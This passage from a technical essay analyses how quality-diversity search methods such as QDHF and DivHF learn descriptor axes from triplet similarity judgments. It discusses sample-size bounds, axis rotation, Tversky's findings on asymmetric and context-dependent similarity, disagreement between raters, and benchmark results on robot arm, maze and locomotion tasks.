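With n items, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplet questions, or about 32 million for 400 solutions. Jamieson and Nowak proved that determining all the answers takes at least on the order of d·n·log n questions, where d is the number of dimensions. Their proof adds one item at a time. The boundaries halfway between each pair of the k items already placed divide the space into on the order of k²ᵈ regions, and each region corresponds to a different ranking of those items by distance from the new one. An answer can at best halve the number of possible regions, so finding the right one takes on the order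 of d·log k answers. Adding these up over all n items gives the bound. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 400 solutions in two dimensions is about 6,900 answers.

This is only a lower bound. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that about as many answers are also enough if each question depends on the earlier answers. Their algorithm skips any question whose answer is already implied by earlier ones. In simulations with up to 30 items in one, two and three dimensions, the number of questions grew roughly as the conjecture predicts, though they ran each setting only five times. They also proved that when questions are chosen at random, settling every comparison takes on the order of n³ questions, nearly all of them, because a few particular comparisons mark the edges of each region and a random selection usually misses some.

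A search does not need to settle every close call. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) showed in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* that answers to on the order of d·n·log n random comparisons are enough to predict new judgments nearly as well as the true space would, even if some are wrong. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses this rule to decide how many triplet judgments to collect from language models.

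These counts all apply to methods that place each item separately. QDHF learns one set of weights for all solutions, so the number of features matters more than the number of solutions. Jain, Mason and Nowak show that with shared weights, the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times the number of axes, if the features vary about equally in every direction. For QDHF, that product is the number of weights in the projection.

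| Task | Features | Weights | Answers | Answers per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm with ten joints | 20 | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Robot in a maze | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Images for a text prompt | 512 | 1,024 | 10,000 | about 10 |

The maze task has 500 features because QDHF records two coordinates at each of 250 steps. QDHF probably needs so few similarity judgments because the robot's position barely changes from one step to the next, so the features contain far fewer than 500 independent pieces of information.

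Correlated features create another ambiguity. If every robot in the questions stands still for its last ten steps, we cannot tell from the answers whether the judge looks at the final position or the position ten steps earlier. A projection could use either position, or any mixture of the two, and still predict every answer correctly. The choice matters once the search finds a robot that moves during those steps. Similarly, if every gait that lifts the feet high is also slow, we cannot separate foot height from speed using judgments about those gaits. Better questions can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the rotation, by including solutions where the two features do not vary together.

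### What the features leave out

Asking judges more questions cannot recover a difference that the feature extractor discards. QDHF's maze features, for example, omit which way the robot faces, so a robot that spins on the spot gets the same descriptor as one that stands still in the same place. Suppose a judge says that a third robot is more like the spinning one than the still one. The third robot's descriptor is always equally far from both, so the loss for this answer always equals the margin and training cannot reduce it.

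Such answers limit how accurately the projection can predict unseen judgments. Ding and colleagues suggest using this accuracy to estimate whether QDHF has enough feedback. If accuracy stops rising, however, the cause could be the features, too few axes, an overly simple projection or an inconsistent judge. Asking some questions twice would measure the inconsistency, and refitting with more axes or a non-linear projection would test two of the other explanations. If none of these accounts for the errors, the features are probably the cause, and collecting more judgments would not help.

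DivHF's network is less restricted here, but it can still use only what the trajectory records. If the simulator saves joint angles and speeds but not the sound of the feet, DivHF cannot learn to tell a noisy gait from a quiet one unless the difference also shows in the recorded movement.

### How many axes?

A descriptor with few dimensions may exclude what the judge ignores, according to the information-bottleneck argument, but it may also have too few dimensions to represent what the judge uses. For example, a judge could reasonably say that each of six variations on an ordinary walk (a limp, a prance, a shuffle, a hop, a crouch and a sideways lean) is more like the ordinary walk than like any of the other five. That makes 30 answers, and no arrangement on a plane satisfies them all. If two variations are both closer to the ordinary walk than to each other, the lines from the ordinary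 walk to them must form an angle of more than 60°, and six such angles do not fit into 360°. A plane can fit at most five such variations, a line two and three-dimensional space twelve. With two axes, QDHF would have to put at least two of the six variations closer together than the judge's answers allow.

The theoretical worst case is much more severe. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) proves that, for any D of at least 240, some sets of triplets can be satisfied completely in D dimensions, but not much more than half of the triplets can be satisfied in fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions. Placing the items at random on a line would also satisfy half. The proof uses randomly generated answers, which have no pattern for a small space to capture. Human judgments presumably do have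 patterns, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee for small spaces but doesn't show that two axes do badly in practice. The paper also cites tests on text encoders, in which randomly removing up to half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10 per cent, while removing more than about 90 per cent caused a rapid drop.

When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of axes in DivHF, accuracy rose, which they attribute to the model's greater capacity. The gain is slightly surprising because the simulated judge's own descriptor had only half as many numbers, so the original number of axes should have been enough. Part of the reason could be that cosine similarity compares only the directions of descriptors. If the judge compared gaits by straight-line distance, a two-number descriptor would give DivHF only one angle with which to match the judge's two numbers, whereas a four-number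 descriptor would give it three. Extra axes may also make the network easier to train. Wang and colleagues warn that a space with too many dimensions may be hard for people to understand and for the search to optimise.

The most immediate obstacle to adding axes is the number of cells. The search in the arm experiment tries 100,000 solutions, or 40 per cell in a 50 × 50 grid. Four axes with 50 steps each would make 6.25 million cells, and the search would fill only 1.6 per cent of them even if every solution landed in a different cell. Keeping the total near 2,500 would allow only seven steps per axis, so two solutions would have to differ a lot for the archive to keep both. An archive that defines its cells by reference points instead of a grid can keep the number of cells fixed, but each cell still has to cover more kinds of solution as axes are added.

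### What could fix the axes?

Some searches do not need fixed axes. An archive like AURORA's admits solutions by their distance from their neighbours, so rotating the axes does not affect it. Such an archive could use people's judgments without adding arbitrary borders, although someone would still have to choose the minimum distance. But a person who wants to browse the results, or to ask for something slower or rounder, needs meaningful axes.

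A designer could rotate the learned space so that the first axis follows the direction in which solutions vary most. Two runs that learned the same space would then usually produce the same axes, apart from possible reflections, but those axes would not necessarily be meaningful. This rotation doesn't give repeatable axes when solutions spread equally in all directions, as the arm's tip positions do.

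Another option is to use a different distance measure. *City-block distance* adds up the differences along each axis, so it depends on how the axes are rotated. Measured from (0, 0), the point (1, 0) is 1.0 away and (0.6, 0.6) is 1.2 away. After a 45° rotation, they are 1.41 and 0.85 away. The order reverses, so a judge's answer about which point is closer to (0, 0) would be evidence for one orientation over the other. This would help only if people judge similarity by adding up separate differences.

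A preference for simple explanations can also break the tie. Suppose one axis of a gait descriptor is speed and the other is foot height, each with a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 2. Rotating the space by 45° gives four weights whose absolute values are 0.71 each and add up to 2.83. Both versions predict the same answers, but a penalty on the total size of the weights would favour the first. The penalty has to apply to W. Jain, Mason and Nowak study *sparse* metrics, which ignore most of the features, but they impose sparsity on K. That can show which features matter to a judge, but it doesn't choose the axes.

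In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart and colleagues (2020) used the same principle to find dimensions that people can name. They showed people pictures of three objects and asked which was the odd one out, and so which two were most alike. From almost 1.5 million answers about 1,854 objects, they learned a list of numbers for each object. They required the numbers to be zero or positive and penalised large totals, so most ended up near zero. A rotation would make some of the numbers negative or raise the total, so these rules largely determine the axes. This gave 49 dimensions, many with an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or food.

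There are too many of these dimensions for a grid, since splitting each one in two would already make about 560 trillion cells. Someone could choose two or three named dimensions for each search, but that would restore some of the expert's role. The method also suits objects better than gaits. Most objects are not food or animals at all, so a list of mostly zeros describes them well, whereas every gait has some speed and some foot height. When solutions differ by degree on every dimension, a preference for zeros still selects a set of axes, but there is less reason to expect people to recognise them.

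## Do people agree on what resembles what?

QDHF and DivHF both use a person's answers as evidence of a distance between solutions. Wang and colleagues assume that people have an "internal behavior space" even when they cannot describe it. If so, a person's answers should not depend on the wording of the question or on what else they have just seen. When several people answer, the methods also require them to judge distance in roughly the same way.

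### Alike in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued that calling two things similar means very little until someone names the respect in which they are alike. Counting shared properties doesn't solve this, he said, because if having a property just means belonging to some class of things, every pair shares the same number. Among three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes: the class of those two and the class of all three. Among n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Someone therefore has to decide which properties are important, and that depends on context and interest. In Goodman's example of baggage at an airport, a spectator may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about who owns each bag and where it is going, so each would group the bags differently.

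Naming the respect in which two things are alike removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thought it also made similarity superfluous, since two bags that are alike in weight simply weigh the same. This is awkward for triplet judgments, which are meant for people who cannot name the respect. Goodman accepted the maps of colours and tones that experimenters build from people's comparisons as standard measures under laboratory conditions, if different methods gave nearly the same map. But he argued that the experiments create a measure of similarity more than they reflect one. A learned descriptor is a map of this kind, and it may predict people's answers very well and still miss the differences they would care about when choosing a gait or a picture.

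Psychologists usually reply that the respects in which people judge things similar vary in an orderly way. The task and the items being compared determine which properties count, so a researcher who knows the context can often predict the judgment. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) also concludes that Goodman's critique has real insights but does not justify giving up on similarity. Even when the variation is orderly, the distance that QDHF and DivHF learn still depends on the context in which people answered.

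### How wording and context change the answer

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) tested whether similarity judgments behave like distances. A distance has to be symmetric, meaning A is as far from B as B is from A. Tversky asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with each pair in opposite orders for the two groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

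Tversky explained this with the *contrast model*, which compares lists of features instead of measuring distances:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

S(a, b) is how similar a is to b. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People concentrate on a, the thing they are describing, so α is larger than β, and the features that only a has reduce the similarity more than those that only b has.

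This can reverse the answer to a triplet question. Suppose every feature is equally prominent and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Solution x₁ has seven features, x₂ has nine and shares five with x₁, and x₃ has six and shares four with x₁.

| Question | Similarity for x₂ | Similarity for x₃ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is x₂ or x₃ more like x₁? | 1.4 | 1.8 | x₃ |
| Is x₁ more like x₂ or x₃? | 2.6 | 1.2 | x₂ |

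No distance can fit both answers. QDHF can avoid the contradiction by always using the same wording, but the wording would still affect the axes. In this model, the first wording makes elaborate solutions seem further from everything else than the second does. DivHF asks about pairs without treating either member as the reference, and Tversky expected such questions to produce symmetric judgments. He also thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many other contexts.

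DivHF's question has a different weakness, because it asks for both the most similar pair and the most different pair and treats them as opposite ends of one scale. Tversky had one group of students choose which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group choose which was more different. Most students in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, with 67 per cent calling the two Germanys more similar and 70 per cent calling them more different. The students knew many things that the two Germanys shared and many that set them apart, and people seem to give shared features more weight when the question is about similarity. A single similarity score cannot rank one pair both above and below another. Such cases may be uncommon, since ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries had a correlation of −0.98.

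Similarity judgments also depend on which other items are shown. When one group was asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland for another group, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. Some people who would have chosen Sweden may have chosen Norway instead, but that would not explain why the effect also appeared when people ranked all the options. The shift in this example is extreme, and the average across 20 such comparisons was 9 percentage points.

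According to Tversky, people sort the items they are comparing into groups and give more weight to the features that separate the groups. A feature that every item shares doesn't help with sorting, so it loses its weight. This could make QDHF's batches of judgments inconsistent with each other. A judge may hardly notice how high the robots lift their feet when most of them fall over, but foot height may be the most obvious difference once they can all walk. The early and late answers would then reflect different weightings, but QDHF fits one distance to all of them.

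### When judges look for different things

Tversky noted that people sometimes struggle to judge the overall similarity of figures that vary in colour and shape, and go by one or the other. Suppose judges are shown a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and are asked which of two pictures is more like the red circle. Half the judges go only by colour and half only by shape, and a judge tosses a coin when the two pictures are the same on that attribute. The table gives their answers.

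| Choice | Judges who go by colour | Judges who go by shape | Most answers that one space can predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square or blue circle | red square | blue circle | 50% |
| Red square or blue square | red square | coin toss | 75% |
| Blue circle or blue square | coin toss | blue circle | 75% |

Questions about the other three pictures follow the same pattern, so a single space can predict at most 67 per cent of all the answers. A separate space for each group would predict 83 per cent, and the remaining errors would all come from coin tosses. Collecting more answers would not raise either figure.

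The pooled space may still be useful. The best single arrangement puts the four pictures at the corners of a square, with colour along one side and shape along the other. An archive of 50 × 50 cells on those axes would hold 50 shades, each in 50 shapes. Many of these pictures would seem to be duplicates to a judge who cares about colour, and there would be fewer shades than if colour had the whole archive, but the search would still produce a range of colours.

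Pooling judges' answers does more harm when the judges use more attributes than there are axes, since some attributes then have to share an axis or drop out. It also disadvantages judges in the minority. If 70 per cent of the judges go by colour and the rest by shape, the space that predicts the most answers will match the majority's answers whenever colour and shape conflict. Shape may then have little influence on which solutions survive.

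If half the people choose the red square and half choose the blue circle, the pooled answers look the same as if everyone had guessed. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same people the same questions again, or by telling everyone which attribute to use.

### What happens when the question names the attribute

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) collected 24,591 annotations in which people compared the diversity of two sets of generated images (*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*). They began with a pilot on ten combinations of a subject and an attribute, such as flowers and colour. One set might contain roses in different colours and the other different kinds of red flower. The roses were the intended answer because they varied in colour. Raters could also answer that the sets were equally diverse or that they were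 unable to say.

When the question named only the subject, expert raters gave the intended answer in 30.0 per cent of cases with sets of four images and 26.7 per cent with sets of eight. When the question also named the attribute, the figures rose to 82.5 and 53.3 per cent. For sets of eight, asking the raters to count the different colours, materials or styles before answering raised the figure to 77.9 per cent.

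The figures are low partly because the question was ambiguous. A rater who sees only the word "flower" has good reason to call eight kinds of flower more diverse than eight roses. These results show that people do not reliably settle on the attribute the researchers have in mind, but they don't show that people disagree with one another, since the raters could all have counted kinds of flower and still scored badly. The gain from counting suggests that people also find it hard to keep track of even a named attribute across 16 pictures.

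Naming the attribute also does not guarantee that people can see the intended differences. One pilot set was supposed to show chairs in eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four. The prompts had probably asked for materials such as metal, iron and aluminium, which looked much the same.

In the main study, 20 people compared sets of images from five generators across 86 combinations of subject and attribute, with five people rating each pair of sets. Albuquerque and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of generators. Raters in the main study were always told which attribute to compare, so there is no matching figure for raters who had to choose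 their own.

Albuquerque and colleagues then checked whether a common automatic measure, the *Vendi Score*, agreed with the raters. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n images in a set, where each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and summarise how the images cluster. The result is roughly the number of different images in the set. Eight identical images score 1, and eight with no similarity to one another score 8. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75.

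The score depends entirely on the similarities it is computed from. The four coloured shapes score 2 if only colour counts, 2 if only shape counts and 4 if any difference makes two pictures completely dissimilar. Albuquerque and colleagues computed the similarities from the features of general-purpose image networks. They left out comparisons that raters had called equal, so guessing would have matched the raters 50 per cent of the time. With the best features, the Vendi Score matched the raters' choice of the more varied set about 65 per cent of the time. This rose to about 80 per cent when the raters' counts differed by more than four, which happened in about a quarter of comparisons. The measure can therefore detect large differences in variety, but it is not much use when two sets are similarly varied.

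### Different kinds of sameness in text

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to judge pairs of answers that language models had given to the same prompt. Three people rated each of 90 pairs for overall similarity on a five-point scale. A day later they rated the same pairs separately for similarity in meaning and in form (layout, sentence structure and tone). Both affected the overall ratings, which had a correlation of 0.71 with meaning after allowing for form, and 0.33 with form after allowing for meaning.

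Researchers usually measure the similarity of two texts by using an *embedding*, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, this measure had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Its correlation with their ratings of similarity in form was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is. The first was long, with headings and lists, and the second was short and partly wrong. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but the raters' average similarity scores were 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

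If a search for varied texts used the raw embedding as its descriptor, it could therefore put answers that look very different to people in the same cell. Learning a projection from people's judgments might help, because it can enlarge a difference that the embedding captures only faintly, but it can't recover one that the embedding omits.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that much of the embedding similarity between answers comes from the prompt they share. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt, which shared a language, a topic and a rough length, scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Tversky found that people tend to discount what every item has in common, but cosine similarity includes it. QDHF's linear projection avoids this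 problem if it uses straight-line distance, because any feature with the same value for every solution cancels out.

The raters in the study by Qiu and colleagues agreed much less than those who compared images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for overall similarity, 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. Telling raters what to compare seems to have helped with form, where people can see at a glance whether an answer has headings and lists. It did not help with meaning, perhaps because raters still had to decide whether the main point or the details matter more, while a criterion like "the colour of the flower" leaves much less to decide.

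Raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Each saw three pairs a second time, in reverse order and after at least 12 other items, which gave 24 repeated judgments on each scale. None of these ratings moved by more than one point. Two different people were within one point of each other in 78 per cent of comparisons for overall similarity, 82 per cent for meaning and 84 per cent for form. This is consistent with each person having a fairly stable sense of similarity that differs from other people's. But 24 repeats are few, and some raters may have remembered their first answers. Differences in how people used the five-point scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. Triplet questions would avoid this problem, because raters would only choose which pair is more alike.

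### Design ideas and robot movements

People find it hard to explain their ratings of how novel a design idea is, so Ahmed, Ramachandran and colleagues (2018) studied these judgments using triplet questions like QDHF's in *Interpreting Idea Maps*. They turned the answers into two-dimensional maps and proposed that an idea far from all the others is novel. Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues used similar comparisons from a crowd to measure the diversity of whole sets of ideas.

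*From Concept to Manufacturing* (2023) repeated the mapping with GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. GPT-4V answered all 360 possible triplet questions about ten sketches. A countertop jet turbine for frothing milk was the most novel sketch according to GPT-4V's answers, the pooled human answers and an expert. But individual people's maps varied, probably because people used different criteria, and the paper concludes that a definitive standard for the similarity of sketches would be hard to establish.

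Agreement about the jet turbine is weak evidence that people share a distance measure, because the turbine would stand out from other milk frothers by almost any criterion. An archive also has to separate the more ordinary designs, and how a person would separate those depends more on the criterion they use.

Some disagreement may come from forcing people to choose when they see no real resemblance. *StructSim* (2026) showed participants a design idea and two variants and asked which variant was more similar to the original, but also let them answer that neither was similar. QDHF has no such option, so it records a guess in the same way as a confident answer.

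Bobu and colleagues pooled different people's similarity judgments to learn one shared space before learning each person's preferences. The approach assumes that people notice the same features and differ only in what they want. The shared space helped recover individual preferences, but the effect, though statistically significant, was much smaller than in simulation.

Bobu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the interface, which made the movements hard to compare. Disagreement between people could be another cause. The simulated judge always compared movements by the same four features: the arm's distance from the table, from a laptop and from a person, and whether it held its load upright. The real participants may have given these features different weights or noticed others, and pooling their answers would have obscured those differences.

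### Keeping judges and respects apart

A model could let judges share the same axes but give each of them different weights. If a and b are the descriptors of two solutions, the distance for judge j would be given by

dⱼ(a, b)² = wⱼ₁(a₁ − b₁)² + wⱼ₂(a₂ − b₂)²

where the weights wⱼ₁ and wⱼ₂ cannot be negative. For the coloured shapes, with colour on the first axis and shape on the second, weights of 1 and 0 describe the judges who go by colour, and 0 and 1 those who go by shape. This model would predict 83 per cent of the answers, the same as two separate spaces. It adds only one number for each judge, because only the ratio of the two weights affects which pair is closer.

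Such a model could also use disagreement between judges to determine the direction of the axes, which one judge's straight-line distances cannot do. If the axes were rotated by 45°, each would mix colour and shape. No choice of weights could describe a judge who ignores shape, because any weight on either axis would count some shape. Separate axes for colour and shape would therefore fit the judges' answers better.

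To fit these weights, researchers would have to record who gave each answer and collect enough answers from each person or group. The losses in QDHF and DivHF use only the answers. Wang and colleagues leave handling different people's preferences to future work, and their experiments could not have tested it because one simulated judge answered every question.

Some evidence on separating the respects in which things resemble each other comes from work on measuring diversity, not searching for it. Albuquerque and colleagues tried to make image features focus on a named attribute by giving the network a question with each picture, such as what colour the flower was. These questions did not work consistently better than an irrelevant one about where the Eiffel Tower is, which suggests that the features depended mostly on the picture. They had more success with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model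 that can read images. When they named the attribute and told the model to count, it matched the intended answers in the pilot more often than the human raters did, but this approach requires somebody to name the attribute first.

Even with a perfect model of every judge, the designer of an archive must decide what to do when judges disagree. A grid has only one set of cells, so the designer must either choose whose weights determine the cell widths or keep a separate archive for each group of judges and divide the search among the archives.

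## Does search along learned axes recover the diversity a simulated judge has in mind?

Researchers write a simulated judge's descriptor themselves, so they can check a learned descriptor against it. The method under test receives only the judge's answers. The researchers then sort the solutions it found into a separate archive built on the judge's axes, and compute coverage and the QD score there. A search that used those axes from the start shows roughly the best score the method could reach. This check isn't possible with human judges, because nobody can write down the descriptor behind their answers.

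### The arm and the maze

Ding and colleagues ran this test 20 times on the ten-joint arm, with 1,000 judgments in each run, and 10 times on the maze, with 200 in each. They divide the QD score by the number of cells and scale it so that a perfect solution in every cell would score 100. They calculate it both for everything the search generated, including solutions it threw away (the *all-solutions* score), and for the final archive alone (the *archive* score). The table gives the average scores.

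| Source of the axes | Arm, all solutions | Arm, archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's own descriptor | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA, autoencoder, retrained during the search | 53.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| AURORA, principal components, retrained during the search | 45.9 | 18.3 | 39.0 | 18.0 |
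| AURORA, autoencoder, trained once | 38.5 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 22.3 |
| AURORA, principal components, trained once | 38.4 | 14.2 | 35.5 | 22.9 |

QDHF's all-solutions score nearly matches that of a search given the right axes. At some point in the run, QDHF generated good arms for almost every position that the other search reached, and the same is true of the maze. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that QDHF can be used when no hand-written descriptor is available.

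QDHF looks much worse on the archive score, which is closer to what a user receives. A user could keep a log of all 100,000 arms that the search tried, but would need a descriptor to pick a varied set from it, and in a real application only the learned descriptor is available. The all-solutions score uses the judge's axes to make that selection, which no user could do. It does show that the learned axes led the search to arms that vary along the judge's axes, which is useful to know if the aim is to explore.

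The arms that QDHF kept were as good as those from the search on the true axes, but less varied. The average quality of the filled cells (QD score divided by coverage) is about 94 out of 100 in both archives. QDHF generated arms for about 1,930 of the 2,500 cells on the judge's axes, but its final archive covered only about 1,500. The search on the true axes filled about 1,990.

In the maze, QDHF reached about 1,280 cells but kept solutions for only 680. Its archive score of 22.5 is slightly below QDHF-Base's 23.7 and about the same as AURORA's best score of 22.9, although AURORA used no judgments. QDHF's archive covered a little more of the maze than QDHF-Base's, 27.2 per cent against 24.4, but its solutions had lower quality scores on average. On the measure that matters to a user, the maze results give little reason to collect judgments.

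### Why the archive loses solutions that the search found

Part of the loss may come from the arbitrary rotation of the learned space. Turning a square space by 45° halves the number of usable cells, which in the maze would reduce the 1,315 cells filled by the search on the true axes to about 660, close to the 680 that QDHF kept. This match could be a coincidence, since the learned axes may also have squeezed parts of the maze together. But the arm results also fit the rotation explanation, because the arm's tip can reach a disc, which looks the same at any rotation, and QDHF lost much less there.

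Even for the arm, a rotated grid does not line up with the judge's grid. Two arms in neighbouring cells of the learned archive can fall into the same cell of the judge's archive, leaving the next cell empty. Running MAP-Elites on the judge's own axes, rotated by 45°, would show how much of the loss comes from rotation alone and how much comes from the learned distances.

How bad the loss is depends on its cause, even though coverage is about 27 per cent either way. If rotation explains most of the loss, the user of QDHF's maze archive gets a coarser selection that still reaches every part of the maze. If the learned distances are wrong, whole corridors might be missing.

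Rotation cannot explain why AURORA did so much worse than QDHF on the arm task. With an autoencoder retrained during the search, AURORA found arms for 63.2 per cent of the judge's cells but kept arms for only 18.9 per cent. Its axes separated arms by differences that did not affect the judge's similarity judgments, and arms with different tip positions competed for the same cells.

### Judgments or retraining?

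QDHF differs from most of its rivals by using judgments and by relearning its axes during the run. The AURORA variants let us separate the effects of these two differences. Retraining raised the arm's all-solutions score from 38.5 to 53.0 for AURORA with an autoencoder. QDHF-Base, which uses judgments without retraining, scored 54.5, and QDHF, which does both, scored 72.5. Judgments and retraining therefore each helped by about the same amount, and using both worked better than using either alone.

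How well a method explored the maze depended almost entirely on whether it retrained its axes during the search, rather than on whether it used judgments. The three methods that learned their axes just once, with or without judgments, scored between 35.5 and 35.9. The methods that updated their axes scored 39.0, 40.0 and 42.0. QDHF scored highest, but its lead of 2.0 over AURORA is about as large as the spread between runs.

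AURORA's low scores on the arm also partly reflect how Ding and colleagues set it up. They ran every method on a grid with two learned axes, which keeps the comparison even. But AURORA normally has no grid, and it resets the minimum distance between solutions each time it retrains, as *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes. Grillotti and Cully gave it ten axes in their own tests on a maze, a six-legged robot and an air-hockey task. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA performed almost as well as MAP-Elites with hand-written descriptors on simulated robots. QDHF's results show that judgments are a better source of two axes for a grid than the data alone, at least for the arm, but not that QDHF would beat AURORA in its usual form.

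### When the judge makes mistakes

Ding and colleagues reversed a random share of the answers in the arm task to imitate careless judges. The table gives the average QD score and, after the ±, its spread between runs.

| Answers reversed | All solutions | Archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 0.9 |
| 5% | 72.4 ± 0.8 | 55.6 ± 0.7 |
| 10% | 68.3 ± 4.7 | 44.5 ± 11.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 ± 5.1 | 35.4 ± 10.1 |

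When 5 per cent of the simulated judge's answers were wrong, QDHF's scores barely changed. At 20 per cent, QDHF still scored higher on average than QDHF-Base did with perfect answers, which Ding and colleagues regard as a sign of robustness. I find this convincing for the all-solutions score, but in the archive QDHF leads by 35.4 to 31.8, a small difference compared with a spread of 10.

The increase in variation between runs may matter more than the drop in the average score. Runs with perfect answers gave similar results, but when a tenth of the answers were reversed, the archive score varied by more than 11 points either way. A user who ran the search once might therefore get a good archive or a poor one, and would find it hard to tell which without the judge's descriptor.

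An error rate of 20 per cent is not extreme for people. Two judges who each err independently on a fifth of the questions agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²), and people who go by different attributes may agree less often than that. But random reversals are a mild kind of error, because they have no consistent direction and average out with more answers. A judge who looks at the elbow when the others look at the tip is wrong, from the others' point of view, in the same way every time, so extra answers from that judge pull the axes further towards the elbow.

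The test reversed answers to easy questions as often as answers to hard ones, but people presumably make most of their mistakes when two solutions are almost equally similar to the reference. Reversing those answers hardly changes the distances that the projection has to fit, so real carelessness might do less damage than the table suggests, although real disagreement might do more.

### Four walking robots

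Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. The judge's descriptor was the share of time each foot touches the ground. The judge answered 25,000 questions, each about three recorded movements. DivHF's network processes each recording forwards and backwards, and Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler network. They also compared DivHF's loss with one that, like QDHF's, subtracts one similarity from the other. An autoencoder learned a descriptor from the recordings without any judgments.

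Each version was scored on how often it put all three pairs in the judge's order on new questions. There are six possible orders, so guessing would score 0.167.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DivHF | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.719 | 0.312 |
| Full network, QDHF's type of loss | 0.487 | 0.521 | 0.444 | 0.395 |
| Simple network, DivHF's loss | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.261 |
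| Simple network, QDHF's type of loss | 0.347 | 0.501 | 0.453 | 0.288 |
| Autoencoder, no judgments | 0.171 | 0.246 | 0.365 | 0.251 |

Every version that used judgments predicted the judge better than the autoencoder did, though on Humanoid the advantage was sometimes tiny. On HalfCheetah the autoencoder barely beat guessing, which supports the idea that what varies most in the data isn't necessarily what a judge cares about. DivHF was the most accurate on three of the four robots. On Humanoid it got the full order right less than a third of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that Humanoid is harder because it has the largest search space of the four.

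Wang and colleagues compare DivHF with QDHF by training DivHF's full network with QDHF's type of loss. This version uses DivHF's network instead of QDHF's linear projection, and it learns the axes only once, before the search begins. In the arm experiment, updating the axes during the run raised QDHF's all-solutions score from 54.5 to 72.5, so the timing can matter a lot. The formula they give for the loss also has no margin and does not stop at zero once an answer is right. Their results therefore compare two ways of fitting the same network to the same answers, and do not show whether DivHF or QDHF is better as a complete method.

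To score the searches, Wang and colleagues put the solutions from each generation into an archive built on the true foot-contact descriptor. The table gives the average QD scores in thousands. Each robot has its own quality score, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's own descriptor | 2,550 | 700 | 797 | 725 |
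| DivHF | 853 | 354 | 279 | 350 |
| Full network, QDHF's type of loss | 947 | 324 | 62 | 363 |
| Simple network, DivHF's loss | 1,071 | 258 | 248 | 334 |
| Simple network, QDHF's type of loss | 1,368 | 227 | 61 | 314 |
| Autoencoder, no judgments | 749 | 210 | 26 | 289 |

Search on the true axes scored between 2.0 and 3.0 times as much as DivHF, and the four ratios average 2.475. For QDHF, the ratio over all solutions is 1.03 on the arm and 1.02 in the maze, and in the final archive it is 1.33 on the arm and 1.90 in the maze. DivHF therefore fell further short of its target than QDHF did on both measures, although the walking robots are a harder test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the large gap and expect further work to reduce it.

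With the full network, the choice of loss made little consistent difference to the search. DivHF's loss gave the higher QD score on Walker2D and Ant, and QDHF's type of loss did so on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The only large difference was on Ant, where the score with DivHF's loss was 4.5 times as high.

### Does better prediction lead to better search?

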